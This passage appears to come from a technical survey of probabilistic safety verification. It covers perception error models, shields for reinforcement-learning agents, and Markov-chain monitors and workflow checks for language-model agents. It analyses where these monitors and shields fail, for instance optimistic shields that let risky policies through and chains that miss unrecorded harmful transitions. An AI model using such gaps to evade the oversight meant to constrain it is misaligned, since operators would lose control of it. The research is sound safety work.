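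Belief updates go wrong in the same way. For the robot that believed the way was clear with probability 0.97, a second "clear" reading reduces the probability that the way is blocked from 0.026 to 0.003 if the errors are independent. If the same glare would have caused both readings, that probability stays at 0.026.

Păsăreanu and colleagues' model assumes independence in two more places. It treats errors in position and heading as independent, which they acknowledge is a simplification. It also treats failures of a check on the network's internal values as independent. In their data, 82.1 per cent of the images pass this check. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it gives up after a set number of failures. With a limit of ten, the probability of giving up would be about $3\times10^{-8}$ if the failures were independent, but 0.179 if fog caused them and didn't lift.

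In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) clarified how much persistent conditions matter for TaxiNet by dividing the images into bright and dark ones. The network's heading estimates were right for 91.25 per cent of the bright images but only 53.87 per cent of the dark ones. They built a separate table for each group and computed the worst-case probability of failure over 40 steps, for an aircraft with a probability of at least 0.9 of starting on the centre line and heading straight.

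| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn again at every step | 0.307 |

The last row corresponds to the single table. It overstates the risk of a bright trip tenfold and understates the risk of a dark one by nearly half. It is reasonably close to the average risk over all trips. The accuracy figures imply that about 43 per cent of the images were bright, and if the same share of trips were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average risk would be about 0.33. But an operator who can choose when to taxi needs the separate figures, because they show that the system is far safer in daylight.

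### Better tables, and checks on them

Splitting the table by lighting puts the missing variable back into the state. It also lets the analyst leave the order of light and dark stretches open. Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's probable position with two properties. If it holds at the start of any 20-step stretch, bright or dark, then the probability of failure in that stretch is at most $\varepsilon$, and the condition holds again at the end for the runs that haven't failed. After $k$ stretches in any order, the probability of failure is then at most

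$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

For TaxiNet they found such a condition with $\varepsilon = 0.306$, which already allows a failure probability of 0.52 after two stretches. For bright stretches alone, they could use $\varepsilon = 0.01$. Someone still has to identify lighting as the variable to split on, and rain on the lens would need a separate table. The model also still treats errors within each stretch as independent.

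An error table can also be too coarse. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) study a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They sort the distance to the obstacle into bins and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each. Detection is harder from further away, so a bin's average rate can be too optimistic for its far end. They therefore fit a curve to all the data and widen each bin's interval by the amount the curve changes across that bin. Narrow bins need less widening, but they contain fewer images and so start with wider intervals.

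In a driving simulator, 330 of 500 braking runs ended in a crash. Models built from single estimated rates gave safety probabilities that missed the true value at every bin width. The widened intervals always included it, while unwidened intervals did so only for narrow bins. This is good evidence for using ranges instead of single rates, but the method still assumes that each detection depends only on the current distance. The 181,000 images behind the intervals also came from only 500 runs. If images from the same run tend to fail together, they contain less information than independent images would, and the intervals are too narrow.

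Even a good table of a network's error rates may not fit the environment where the system will be used. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, first build an interval MDP from data and compute a bound on the probability of failure. They then collect data in the new environment and use Bayes' rule to compute, for each state, the probability that the network's error rates in that environment lie within the intervals. The result is a nested guarantee, such as 0.9 confidence that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 0.99.

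Combining the states' confidences into one number is the weak point. Peper and colleagues recommend the median, because a few states with little data would lower the minimum. But the guarantee holds only if the intervals fit in every state at once, and up to half the states can have a confidence below the median. Even the minimum is too high, because if 15 states each fit with probability 0.95, independently, the probability that all of them fit is only 0.46. The model also draws the environmental conditions again at every time step, so here too it would misrepresent a dark evening that lasts for the whole trip.

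A set of possible states avoids the assumption of independence, because it has no probabilities to multiply. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses data to work out which true states could have produced each output of a perception network, and corrects the network's estimate while the vehicle drives. With perfect perception, the vehicle was safe in all 54 simulated driving scenarios, but with the network alone, it hit the car in front or left its lane in 45. The correction prevented 33 of these failures and caused no new ones. In the other 12, the true state was outside the set the method had worked out from the network's output, so its safety theorem didn't apply.

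## Can a bound be enforced while the agent runs?

Correcting a perception network's output gives a vehicle better information, but the vehicle can still choose a dangerous action. A shield sits between the agent and its environment, checks each proposed action against a model, and replaces any that are too risky.

Shields are most useful for agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent tries dangerous actions as well as safe ones, and it keeps changing its policy, so a proof about one version doesn't cover the next. A shield's guarantee, if it has one, covers every policy the agent might learn, because the guarantee depends only on the model and the actions the shield allows.

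### From a model to a list of allowed actions

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure behind TempestPy, a library that adds shields to standard learning software. The designer supplies an MDP of the environment and a set of harmful states. For each state $s$, the software computes the minimum risk $x_s$, the lowest probability of harm that any policy can achieve from there. The risk of an action is then the risk of taking it once and acting as safely as possible afterwards:

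$$q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\cdot x_{s'}.$$

At the crossing, looking while the view is blocked has a risk of 0.01, because the robot can still wait until it can see. Going at once has a risk of 0.05. If the designer sets a limit of 0.02, the shield allows only "look" in *blocked* and only "go" in *clear*.

A pre-shield offers the agent only the allowed actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to work with a restricted choice. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces a forbidden choice, for instance with braking. This works with any learning algorithm but can distort learning, since the agent may attribute the result of the replacement to its own choice. If every action in a state exceeds the risk limit, the shield usually allows the least risky one.

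The list covers states of the model, so separate code has to translate the robot's observations into those states. If a camera misses an oncoming cart, the shield looks up the wrong state and lets the robot proceed.

### Allowing no risk at all

The classical shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues applied to reinforcement learning in 2018, sets the limit to 0. It allows an action only if every state that could follow has a minimum risk of 0. Harmful states have a risk of 1, so an agent that starts in a state with a minimum risk of 0 never enters a harmful state, whatever it has learned.

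This shield also never changes a policy that is already certain to avoid harm. Such a policy can't take an action that might lead to a state with a positive minimum risk, because its own risk would then be positive too. The shield therefore allows every action the policy takes. A shield that leaves more policies unchanged is called more permissive, and the classical shield is as permissive as possible among those that rule out all harm.

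But most useful actions carry some risk. Suppose the robot may keep looking after the view has cleared. Its minimum risk while waiting is then 0. "Go" always carries a risk of at least 0.01, so the classical shield blocks it and the robot never crosses. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in a small grid world with slippery cells and a pit. An agent that pursued only its reward fell into the pit with probability 0.125. The classical shield removed that risk but allowed only 2 per cent of the agent's choices.

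### Limiting the risk of each action

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available instead. The designer picks a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 (not the transition function, which has the same symbol), and the shield allows action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$\delta\cdot q(s,a) \leq x_s.$$

The shield allows only the safest actions when $\delta = 1$ and every action when $\delta = 0$. If the safest action has a risk of 0.01 and $\delta$ is 0.5, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 0.02. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has an action available.

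Jansen and colleagues tested this δ-shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. They learned the ghosts' movements from observation and left the dots out of the safety model, which cut one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. The shield looked ten steps ahead. Over 300 training games, it raised the share of wins from 4 to 84 per cent with one ghost, from 4 to 40 with two and from 1 to 7 with three, each in a different maze. With four ghosts, the player won practically no games with or without the shield. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

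These are large improvements, but a game ends only when the player clears the maze or gets caught, so the shielded player still got caught in 93 per cent of games with three ghosts. Jansen and colleagues explain that ten steps are too few to avoid being surrounded. Another possible cause is that they computed the risk from each ghost separately, then combined the results. A player between two ghosts can escape either one by running towards the other, but can't escape both, so the combined figure can be too low.

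A more basic problem is that small risks add up. In an example adapted from Heck and colleagues, the delivery robot passes two junctions and then a final stretch. At each junction it can take a risk-free detour or a shortcut with a crash risk of 0.1. The final stretch has an unavoidable risk of 0.1.

The minimum risk is 0.1 at both junctions. A shortcut followed by the safest choices has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which is less than twice the minimum, so a δ-shield with $\delta = 0.5$ allows both shortcuts. A robot that takes both crashes with probability $1 - 0.9^3 = 0.271$. With ten such junctions, the shield would still allow every shortcut, and a robot that took them all would crash with probability 0.69. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices can make harm likely.

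A fixed limit on each action doesn't solve this. A limit of 0.2 also allows both shortcuts, because each has a risk of 0.19 when the robot considers it, and the total risk again exceeds 0.2. TempestPy uses this kind of limit. Pranger and Könighofer state that their shields provably enforce the chosen threshold, but a threshold above zero is guaranteed only for a single action followed by the safest possible behaviour. A threshold of zero is guaranteed for the whole run. They used a threshold of zero for an agent that had to get past a patrolling opponent to reach its goal, with a model that allowed for the opponent's worst-case moves. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and avoided the opponent, while the unshielded agent kept getting caught throughout training.

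The δ-shield can also block too much. If the minimum risk in a state is 0, the rule forbids every action with any risk, for every $\delta$ above 0. Suppose an operator accepts a total risk of 0.1, and the only danger in the model is one shortcut with a risk of 0.05. No policy can exceed the operator's bound, yet the shield blocks the shortcut.

### Why no shield can keep both promises

Heck and colleagues asked whether a better rule could do for a nonzero risk bound what the classical shield does for zero risk. Such a rule would keep the total risk of every policy within a chosen bound $\nu$ and leave unchanged every policy that already meets the bound. They proved that, for any $\nu$ strictly between 0 and 1, no rule can do both on every model, even if it uses the whole history of the run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its past actions.

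The proof needs only five states. A robot is sent at random to a left or a right yard, with probability 1/2 each. Each yard has a safe exit and a bad exit, and the bad exit always leads to a crash. The operator accepts a crash probability of up to 0.5. A robot that would take the bad exit in only one yard meets this bound exactly, but one that would take it in both is certain to crash.

Suppose we apply a shield with both guarantees to the robot that is certain to crash. The shield has to block a bad exit in at least one yard. Say it does so on the left. A second robot that would take the bad exit on the left but the safe one on the right meets the bound, so the shield should not block it. But in the left yard both robots have the same history and propose the same action, so the shield blocks the second robot too. Similarly, a shield that intervenes only on the right wrongly blocks a robot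 that would take the bad exit only there.

The proof also works for other bounds if a chance event is added before the fork. For a bound of 0.1, suppose the robot crashes on the way with probability 0.05, finishes safely with probability 0.85 and reaches the fork with probability 0.1. The total risk is then exactly 0.1 with one bad exit and 0.15 with two.

The proof depends on the shield having no information about what the agent would have done in the other yard. If the operator could read the agent's entire policy, a model checker could compute the policy's total risk and reject the policy only if that risk was too high. But this would be ordinary verification, and the operator would have to repeat it whenever the agent learned something.

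### Keeping an account of the risk

Heck and colleagues offer two simple shields that each keep one of the promises. The optimistic shield keeps an account of how much riskier the agent's choices have been than the safest ones. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the path up to step $k$, $s_k$ the state at that step, and $q_k$ the risk of the choice made there if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The incurred risk after step $t$ is

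$$\sum_{k=0}^{t} p_k\,(q_k - x_{s_k}).$$

The shield allows a choice as long as this sum stays within the budget $\nu - x_{s_0}$, the difference between the bound and the minimum risk at the start. After that, it allows only the safest actions.

With a bound of 0.2, the robot at the two junctions has a budget of 0.1. The first shortcut uses 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, leaving 0.01. The second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it and the total risk stays at 0.19. The account thus fixes the fault of the δ-shield in this example.

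The optimistic shield fails at the fork. Each bad exit, left or right, uses 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the whole budget. The robot visits only one yard per run, so no run exceeds the budget, but a robot that would take the bad exit in whichever yard it enters still always crashes. The shield leaves every policy within the bound unchanged, but it only guarantees that the choices in each run could have come from some policy that meets the bound. The paper's conclusion lists this shield among those that guarantee safety, which contradicts the paper's theorem and measurements.

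The pessimistic shield assumes instead that the agent does the worst possible thing wherever the shield can't observe it. The agent must make choices that reduce this worst-case risk before it can take risks. At the two junctions the worst-case risk is 0.271, and the robot must lower it by at least 0.071 before it can take a shortcut. Taking the detour at the first junction lowers it by 0.081, to 0.19, so the shield then allows the shortcut at the second. Taking the shortcut first and the detour second also has a total risk of 0.19, but the shield blocks that shortcut because the robot might take the next one too.

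The pessimistic shield keeps every policy within the bound. It blocks a choice only if some policy that exceeds the bound could have made the same choices up to that point. At the fork, this condition does not prevent the shield from blocking both bad exits, even though the operator would accept one of them.

### Dividing up the allowed risk

If only one bad exit is acceptable, a shield can allow the left one and block the right one, or the other way round. It can also let the robot take the left one with probability up to 0.3 and the right one with probability up to 0.7. Each shield guarantees the bound, and none could allow another policy without breaking it. Heck and colleagues call such shields saturated. They proved that every MDP has at least one saturated shield whenever some policy meets the bound, but their general proof doesn't show how to compute one.

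They therefore build shields step by step from a log of the agent's behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take an entry from the log, which consists of a history and the choice the agent made next.
3. Compute the highest risk that any policy could reach if the shield allowed this choice as well.
4. Keep the new permission if that risk is at most $\nu$, and otherwise discard it.
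5. Repeat for the next entry.

The shield guarantees the bound at every stage, and its decisions on all the logged entries match those of some saturated shield. The order of the log determines which one. If the left exit comes first in the log, the shield will never allow the right exit, even if the right exit would have been far more useful.

An online version starts without a log and extends the shield after each run. It blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next run on. Updating the shield during a run would break the guarantee, even though it seems more efficient. At the fork, the shield would immediately allow the bad exit on whichever side the robot was sent to, so a robot that tries to take the bad exit on either side would always crash.

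Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2025), in *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems*, avoid the conflict by computing a single policy instead of shielding arbitrary ones. They add information to the states of the MDP so that conditions on single steps together imply the required probability for whole runs. The impossibility proof doesn't apply because their method isn't guaranteed to leave other policies unchanged. However, the agent has to follow the computed policy.

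### What the shields allow in practice

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four models with 15 to about 87,000 states. The results below are for a delivery drone that pursues only its reward and can crash into other drones. The bound on the crash probability was 0.2, and the percentages are the share of the drone's choices that the shield allowed.

| Shield | Guarantees the bound | 13 × 8 grid: crash probability, choices allowed | 21 × 15 grid: crash probability, choices allowed |
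|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.240, 100% | 0.912, 100% |
| Classical | Yes | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| δ-shield, limiting the added risk | No | 0.240, 100% | 0.139, 92% |
| Optimistic | No | 0.242, 100% | 0.586, 97% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 0, 21% | 0, 16% |
| Built from a log | Yes | 0.200, 66% | 0.200, 74% |
| Built online | Yes | 0.160, 54% | 0.197, 73% |

The δ-shield in the table limits the difference between an action's risk and the minimum risk. The original version limits the ratio instead, but it isn't used here because the minimum risk in these models is 0, which makes it behave like the classical shield. The δ-shield had no effect on the small grid. On the large grid, it stayed within the bound and was more permissive than any shield with a guarantee, so it can be the better choice if somebody checks the result afterwards. The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the classical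 one on any of the four models.

The shields built from a log or built online use almost the whole budget, but they need more data and computation. The log held a million steps, although in most cases about 40,000 were enough to come close to the final result. On the small drone grid, the online shield handled about 700 decisions a second, compared with 2,700 for the classical shield, and needed about 430 MB of extra memory.

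They also work poorly for an agent that rarely repeats itself, since each permission applies to one exact history. For a drone that moved at random on the small grid, the shield built from a log allowed 72 per cent of choices, the same as the classical shield. A version based only on the current state allowed 81 per cent with the same guarantee, but it allowed only 24 per cent for the drone that pursued its reward.

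The people who approve a shield also need to understand it. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) computed a shield with 232,216 entries for a car on a three-lane highway. That is too many to read, so they summarised the shield with small decision trees. The first tree, with 57 nodes, sorts situations by whether all, some or none of the actions are acceptably safe, or whether the car has already broken the safety rule. Further trees, with about 45 nodes on average, show which actions the shield allows in each group of situations.

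When somebody asks why the shield blocks an action, the software lists the most likely paths to harm until their total probability exceeds the limit. In a game on a frozen lake, it justified blocking one move by listing a few paths into holes. Those paths had a total probability of 0.08, above the limit of 0.075. An engineer could use such a list to find an error in the model, such as a path that is impossible on the real lake. Rieder and colleagues haven't yet tested the explanations on users.

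### Shielding while the model is still incomplete

All of these shields need an MDP with known probabilities. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) learn the probabilities while the agent trains. They assume that the designer knows which states can follow each action and that the environment doesn't change. The agent counts what happens after each action. Every 1,000 runs, the software turns the counts into an interval MDP and computes a new shield.

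By default, this shield looks 100 steps ahead. It allows an action if, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, the agent can still avoid harm over those steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows every action whose probability of avoiding harm is within 0.01 of the highest.

An agent that never tries a blocked action can't collect data that might show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and pick any action at random. When they restricted the random choices to allowed actions, the agent eventually stopped exploring after finding one acceptable route, and in two of five test environments it missed routes with higher rewards.

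The method therefore gives no bound on harm during training. In a run of 100 steps, the agent ignores the shield at least once with probability $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 0.994. The shield has no data during the first 1,000 runs, so nearly every action looks too dangerous in the worst case, and the shield mostly uses its fallback rule. The default intervals also lack a statistical guarantee, and the shield does not track past risk. Even so, in most environments the agent came to harm during training about as often as with a shield computed from the true probabilities, and generally less often than with no shield.

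The final policies were often much safer too. In one environment, the agent earns rewards by flying close to a gravity well. Its final policy crashed in 99.2 per cent of runs without a shield, about 4 per cent with the adaptive shield, and 4.5 per cent with a shield with the true probabilities. The shield with the true probabilities let the agent earn more than twice as much reward as the adaptive one, because it didn't have to allow for uncertainty.

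In a model of aircraft collision avoidance, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of runs, although the shield's limit was 5 per cent. The agent had found an imperfect route early and collected a lot of data on it, so the intervals there were narrow. Less familiar actions had wide intervals and looked worse, so the shield kept the agent on the familiar route. A worst-case calculation can therefore favour a familiar action over an unfamiliar one that is safer.

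The number of steps the shield looks ahead also affects safety and reward. In another environment, the agent chooses at the start between a safe road and a more rewarding, dangerous one, and follows it for 100 steps. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, it allowed the dangerous road, and the agent came to harm in 40.1 per cent of runs under the final policy. When it looked 100 steps ahead, it blocked that road, and the figure fell to 0. Near the gravity well, looking 200 steps ahead instead of 6 reduced crashes from 47.1 to 1.5 per cent, but the average reward also fell, from 24.61 to 1.24.

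## Can one chain stand for a language-model agent and its surroundings?

A shield looks up each proposed action in an MDP, so somebody must first write down what every action can lead to. Nobody has done this for an agent that answers customers' emails or cooks dinner. Such an agent is a program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next action, carries it out, and adds the result to the next prompt.

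The Markov model also needs the agent's rule for choosing actions. The delivery robot's rule fits on one line, but a language model has no written rule, and its choices are partly random. Engineers can set the language model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most probable next word, but some variation remains. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, attribute this variation to causes such as rounding in parallel computations and changing server load.

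Some researchers therefore don't separate the agent from its surroundings. They record runs of both together, count how often one situation follows another, and treat the frequencies as a single Markov chain. If $\sigma$ is the agent's policy and $\delta$ describes how the surroundings respond, the counts estimate

$$P(s,s') = \sum_a \sigma(s)(a)\cdot\delta(s,a)(s').$$

Estimating this sum doesn't require knowing $\sigma$ or $\delta$, so the method works for any agent whose situations can be recorded. But the sum can't be split into its two parts.

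### From recorded runs to an alarm

ProbGuard (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a monitor that uses such a chain to predict harm. The paper illustrates it with a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Turning on the stove and fetching a parcel from the porch are each harmless, but it is dangerous for the robot to turn on the stove, go for the parcel and stay away too long.

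The monitor works as follows:

1. An expert chooses predicates, which are true-or-false conditions that matter for safety. Here they are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than the limit.
2. The software converts each recorded moment into a list of truth values, called an abstract state. Three predicates give at most eight abstract states. The expert labels the unsafe ones and rules out impossible states and moves.
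3. The software counts the transitions. With the stove off and the robot in the kitchen, 31 of 184 recorded transitions led to the stove being on, which gives a probability of 16.85 per cent.
4. It smooths the counts so that a permitted move doesn't get probability 0 merely because it never occurred.
5. While the agent runs, the software finds the current abstract state and uses PRISM to compute the PCTL query $P_{=?}[G\ \neg unsafe]$, the probability of never reaching an unsafe state.
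6. If this probability is below a threshold $\theta$, the monitor raises an alarm. It can then stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

If $n_{ij}$ of the $n_i$ transitions from state $i$ led to state $j$, and the expert permits $k_i$ different moves from $i$, the smoothed probability of a permitted move is

$$\hat P(i,j) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i}.$$

With 184 recorded transitions and four permitted moves, a move that never occurred gets a probability of 1/188, or about 0.005. With ten transitions, it would get 1/14, or about 0.07. The estimated risk in a rarely visited state can therefore come mostly from the smoothing.

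Some rules have deadlines, as when a traffic law requires a car to start moving within ten seconds of a green light. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the state for these rules. Without it, the state would be the same whether the light had just turned green or the car had already sat at the green light for nine seconds.

### What the monitor achieved

The driving experiments tested the monitoring method on Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. At $\theta = 0.3$, the monitor gave no false alarms on safe runs from six scenarios and warned before the violation in all seven dangerous scenarios. The average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.84 seconds.

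At $\theta = 0.7$, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe scenario. A monitor that always raises an alarm will do so early, so this figure is weak evidence that it can predict danger. The shortest warning at $\theta = 0.3$ would have been useless because each check took about 101 milliseconds, ten times as long as the warning.

Wang and colleagues compared ProbGuard with REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close a car is to breaking a rule. At the threshold where ProbGuard raised no false alarms, it warned earlier than REDriver's strictest setting in two scenarios, later in three, and at the same time in two. Wang and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for REDriver, so it is unclear which monitor is better overall.

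The household agent did use a language model, GPT-4o-mini from 2024, with its temperature set to zero. These were its average results with different interventions:

| Intervention | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop below 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
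| Stop below 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add a warning to the prompt below 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37 per cent and kept 80.4 per cent of the baseline task completion. Stopping the agent at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60 per cent but kept less than a fifth of the completion. The ratio of unsafe behaviour to completed tasks was higher with warnings (0.29) than with the strictest stopping rule (0.25), but warnings look like the better compromise here because the agent completed more than four times as many tasks.

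Computing the probability took about 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. Since the chain doesn't change during a run, the software can compute the probability for every state in advance, which kept the delay below 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states.

The household results don't show whether the probabilities were necessary. A simple rule that warns the robot whenever it leaves the kitchen with the stove on might do just as well. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement, and found none that compared ProbGuard's trade-off with hard enforcement on the same tasks. They rate the certainty of the evidence for ProbGuard's early warnings as "Very Low", the lowest of four levels, because it comes from a single study in narrow domains.

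### What thirty runs can certify

Wang and colleagues prove a PAC guarantee for the learned chain. They calculate that the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 runs to keep the error in the probability of staying safe to at most 0.1, with 95 per cent confidence. The driving chains need between 185 and 1,016 runs for a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being monitored.

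Wang and colleagues learned each chain from 30 runs, so the PAC theorem gives no guarantee for the chains they tested. Their experiments show that an uncertified chain can be useful, which they acknowledge was their aim.

An error of 0.1 is also large for a safety claim. If the chain gives a 0.95 probability of staying safe, the true probability could be 0.85. Hoeffding's inequality requires 185 runs to estimate one probability to within 0.1, and about 1.8 million to estimate it to within 0.001.

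The driving chains are also hard to estimate accurately because the software records a state every tenth of a second, and the state rarely changes. Many states lead back to themselves with a probability above 99.9 per cent, and moves to other states have probabilities below $10^{-5}$. Small errors in these probabilities can add up to a large error over a long drive. In the strongest version of the theorem, which uses smoothing, the number that measures this effect is between $10^7$ and $10^8$, so the required sample is impractically large.

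Wang and colleagues therefore used unsmoothed frequencies for driving. These require far fewer runs, but they assign zero probability to any move that never occurred in those runs, even a collision.

The theorem also assumes that a true Markov chain exists on the expert's abstract states. If the predicates leave out something that affects what happens next, more runs will only give more precise estimates for the wrong model. Wang and colleagues list this as a main threat to their results and say the PAC guarantee doesn't cover it. The runs must also resemble the agent's later use. The method samples its inputs uniformly by default, but a real household may ask for tea every day and a roast once a year.

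### Why the chain can't predict what an alarm will do

Suppose the chain gives a 0.14 probability of harm when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. In one house, the robot leaves the kitchen 14 per cent of the time, and a pan on the stove always catches fire when it does. Nothing bad happens when the robot stays. In another house, the robot always stays, but a faulty stove starts a fire 14 per cent of the time. Both houses produce the same chain. A warning that persuades the robot to stay would remove the whole risk in the first house and none of it in the second.

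The chain can't distinguish the two houses because it has no actions. It can be used to predict what will happen if everyone carries on as before, but an alarm is meant to change what happens, so Wang and colleagues had to measure the effect of warnings in separate experiments.

Once the warnings are switched on, the old chain no longer describes the agent's behaviour. The operator could fit a new chain to runs with warnings, but if the warnings work, the estimated risk falls, perhaps so far that the monitor stops giving the warnings that keep the risk low. To avoid this, the operator needs to model "warn" and "don't warn" as separate actions, each with its own data.

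Other methods keep the actions. Dantas and colleagues describe AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs and checks it with a probabilistic model checker. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from an existing MDP, adds the language model's policy and uses Storm to check the resulting Markov chain. Gross and Spieker's method for neural networks divides the work in the same way. This approach suits a board game or a simulated warehouse, where somebody can write the MDP. The restriction to memoryless decisions matters more for language-model agents, because their prompts usually contain much of the history.

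### Does the last step determine the next?

Researchers can test the Markov assumption on recorded runs. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) labelled each step of an agent's run by its type, such as searching, editing or running a command. The state in their model is the type of the last step. Models built from twelve public datasets had 7 to 43 states.

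They measured the uncertainty of the next step in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit. For SWE-agent, which repairs software, the uncertainty is 1.06 bits given only the last step and 0.80 bits given the last two. In a Markov chain on these states, the earlier step would make no difference. Earlier steps also helped on runs held back from training, where a predictor with a longer memory reduced the uncertainty from 1.07 to 0.69 bits. For another set of software runs, SWE-smith, knowing the second-to-last step reduced the uncertainty only from 0.63 to 0.55 bits.

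A model can fail this test and still be useful for raising alarms. When Cho and colleagues added a second step of memory to the features they used to predict failure, the predictions got slightly worse on average. A longer memory splits the same data among more states, so each estimate becomes less reliable.

Cho and colleagues also rebuilt ProbGuard without expert predicates, using the type of the last step as its state. They measured how often it gave a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one; random guessing would give 0.5. This version achieved between 0.53 and 0.72 on five datasets, even though they reported the best of 20 settings for each. Their own method achieved between 0.70 and 0.94.

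This isn't a fair test of ProbGuard as designed, because an expert is meant to choose the states, and failing a task is different from causing harm. But it does suggest that ProbGuard's performance depends heavily on its predicates. Cho and colleagues' method also uses information that a plain chain leaves out, such as message length and how often errors occur in each state.

Their models also drop most transitions that occurred only once. That makes sense in a summary of an agent's habits, but it would be a mistake in a safety model. If an agent deleted a customer database in one run out of 2,000, the deletion could be the most important transition in the data.

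A safer procedure would test the chain before using it. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) introduces TraceToChain, which fits both a first-order chain and a second-order one, in which the next state depends on the last two. TraceToChain rejects the first-order chain if the second-order chain fits the data enough better to justify its extra parameters. It also checks whether successful runs take as long as the chain predicts.

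On all 15 artificial datasets with second-order memory, the check on run lengths accepted the first-order chain, while the comparison of memories rejected it. A chain can therefore predict run lengths well even when its states leave out information that affects what happens next. The tests used only artificial or controlled data, so we don't yet know how many real agents would pass.

Software can also find the states. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a language model to simplify the recorded runs, then infers hidden states of behaviour with an automata-learning algorithm. This may recover some of the missing memory, but the inferred states can be harder to connect with a safety rule than a state like "stove on".

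### The same task again, and the next model

Even if its states are well chosen, one chain can hide differences between tasks. Suppose an agent completes 72 per cent of its refund requests. The probability that five attempts at the same request all succeed is $0.72^5$, or about 0.19, if the attempts are independent, but 0.72 if the agent always succeeds on some requests and always fails on the rest. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves in general that such differences make repeated success more likely than it would be if attempts were independent.

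The same applies to harm. If a risk of 0.01 comes from one type of request that always goes wrong, an operator can block that type, but this won't help if every request carries the risk.

Rabanser and colleagues measured how consistent agents are by running each task five times with each of 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. If $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs for one task, they score its consistency as

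$$(2\hat p-1)^2.$$

A task that always succeeds or always fails gets a consistency score of 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04. All the models had low average scores, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. A better model is therefore not necessarily easier to represent with a chain.

The agents tended to choose similar types of action from one run to the next but varied the order. Many safety rules depend on that order. For example, an agent that must check a customer's identity before issuing a refund breaks the rule if it issues the refund first, even if it checks the identity afterward. Many models also gave different results when the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, so a new prompt may require a new chain.

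Changing the language model seems to affect the transition probabilities more than the list of possible transitions. Cho and colleagues built a single model from the runs of four language models on customer-service tasks, and it could reproduce the step sequences of each. They conclude that the tools and tasks shape this structure more than the language model does. But a failure predictor trained on one language model's runs scored 0.88 on average for that model and 0.79 for the others. An operator who upgrades the language model could therefore keep the states but should re-estimate the probabilities.

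### Rules about what the agent may do

If the probabilities are this unstable, one alternative is a workflow graph, which omits them and shows only which steps can follow which, for example from "read request" to "check identity" to "issue refund". A checker can search the graph for any path that reaches a refund without human approval. This search treats the language model as a worst-case scheduler, which may choose any step the graph allows. If no such path exists, the agent cannot issue a refund without approval, provided that the software restricts it to the graph.

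According to Dantas and colleagues, a tool called AgentProof extracts such graphs from four common agent frameworks and checks graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second. Of 18 workflows, 27 per cent had structural defects and 55 per cent failed a rule that required human approval. These findings are useful, and obtaining them did not require probabilities. But many agents plan as they go, so there is no complete graph to check in advance.

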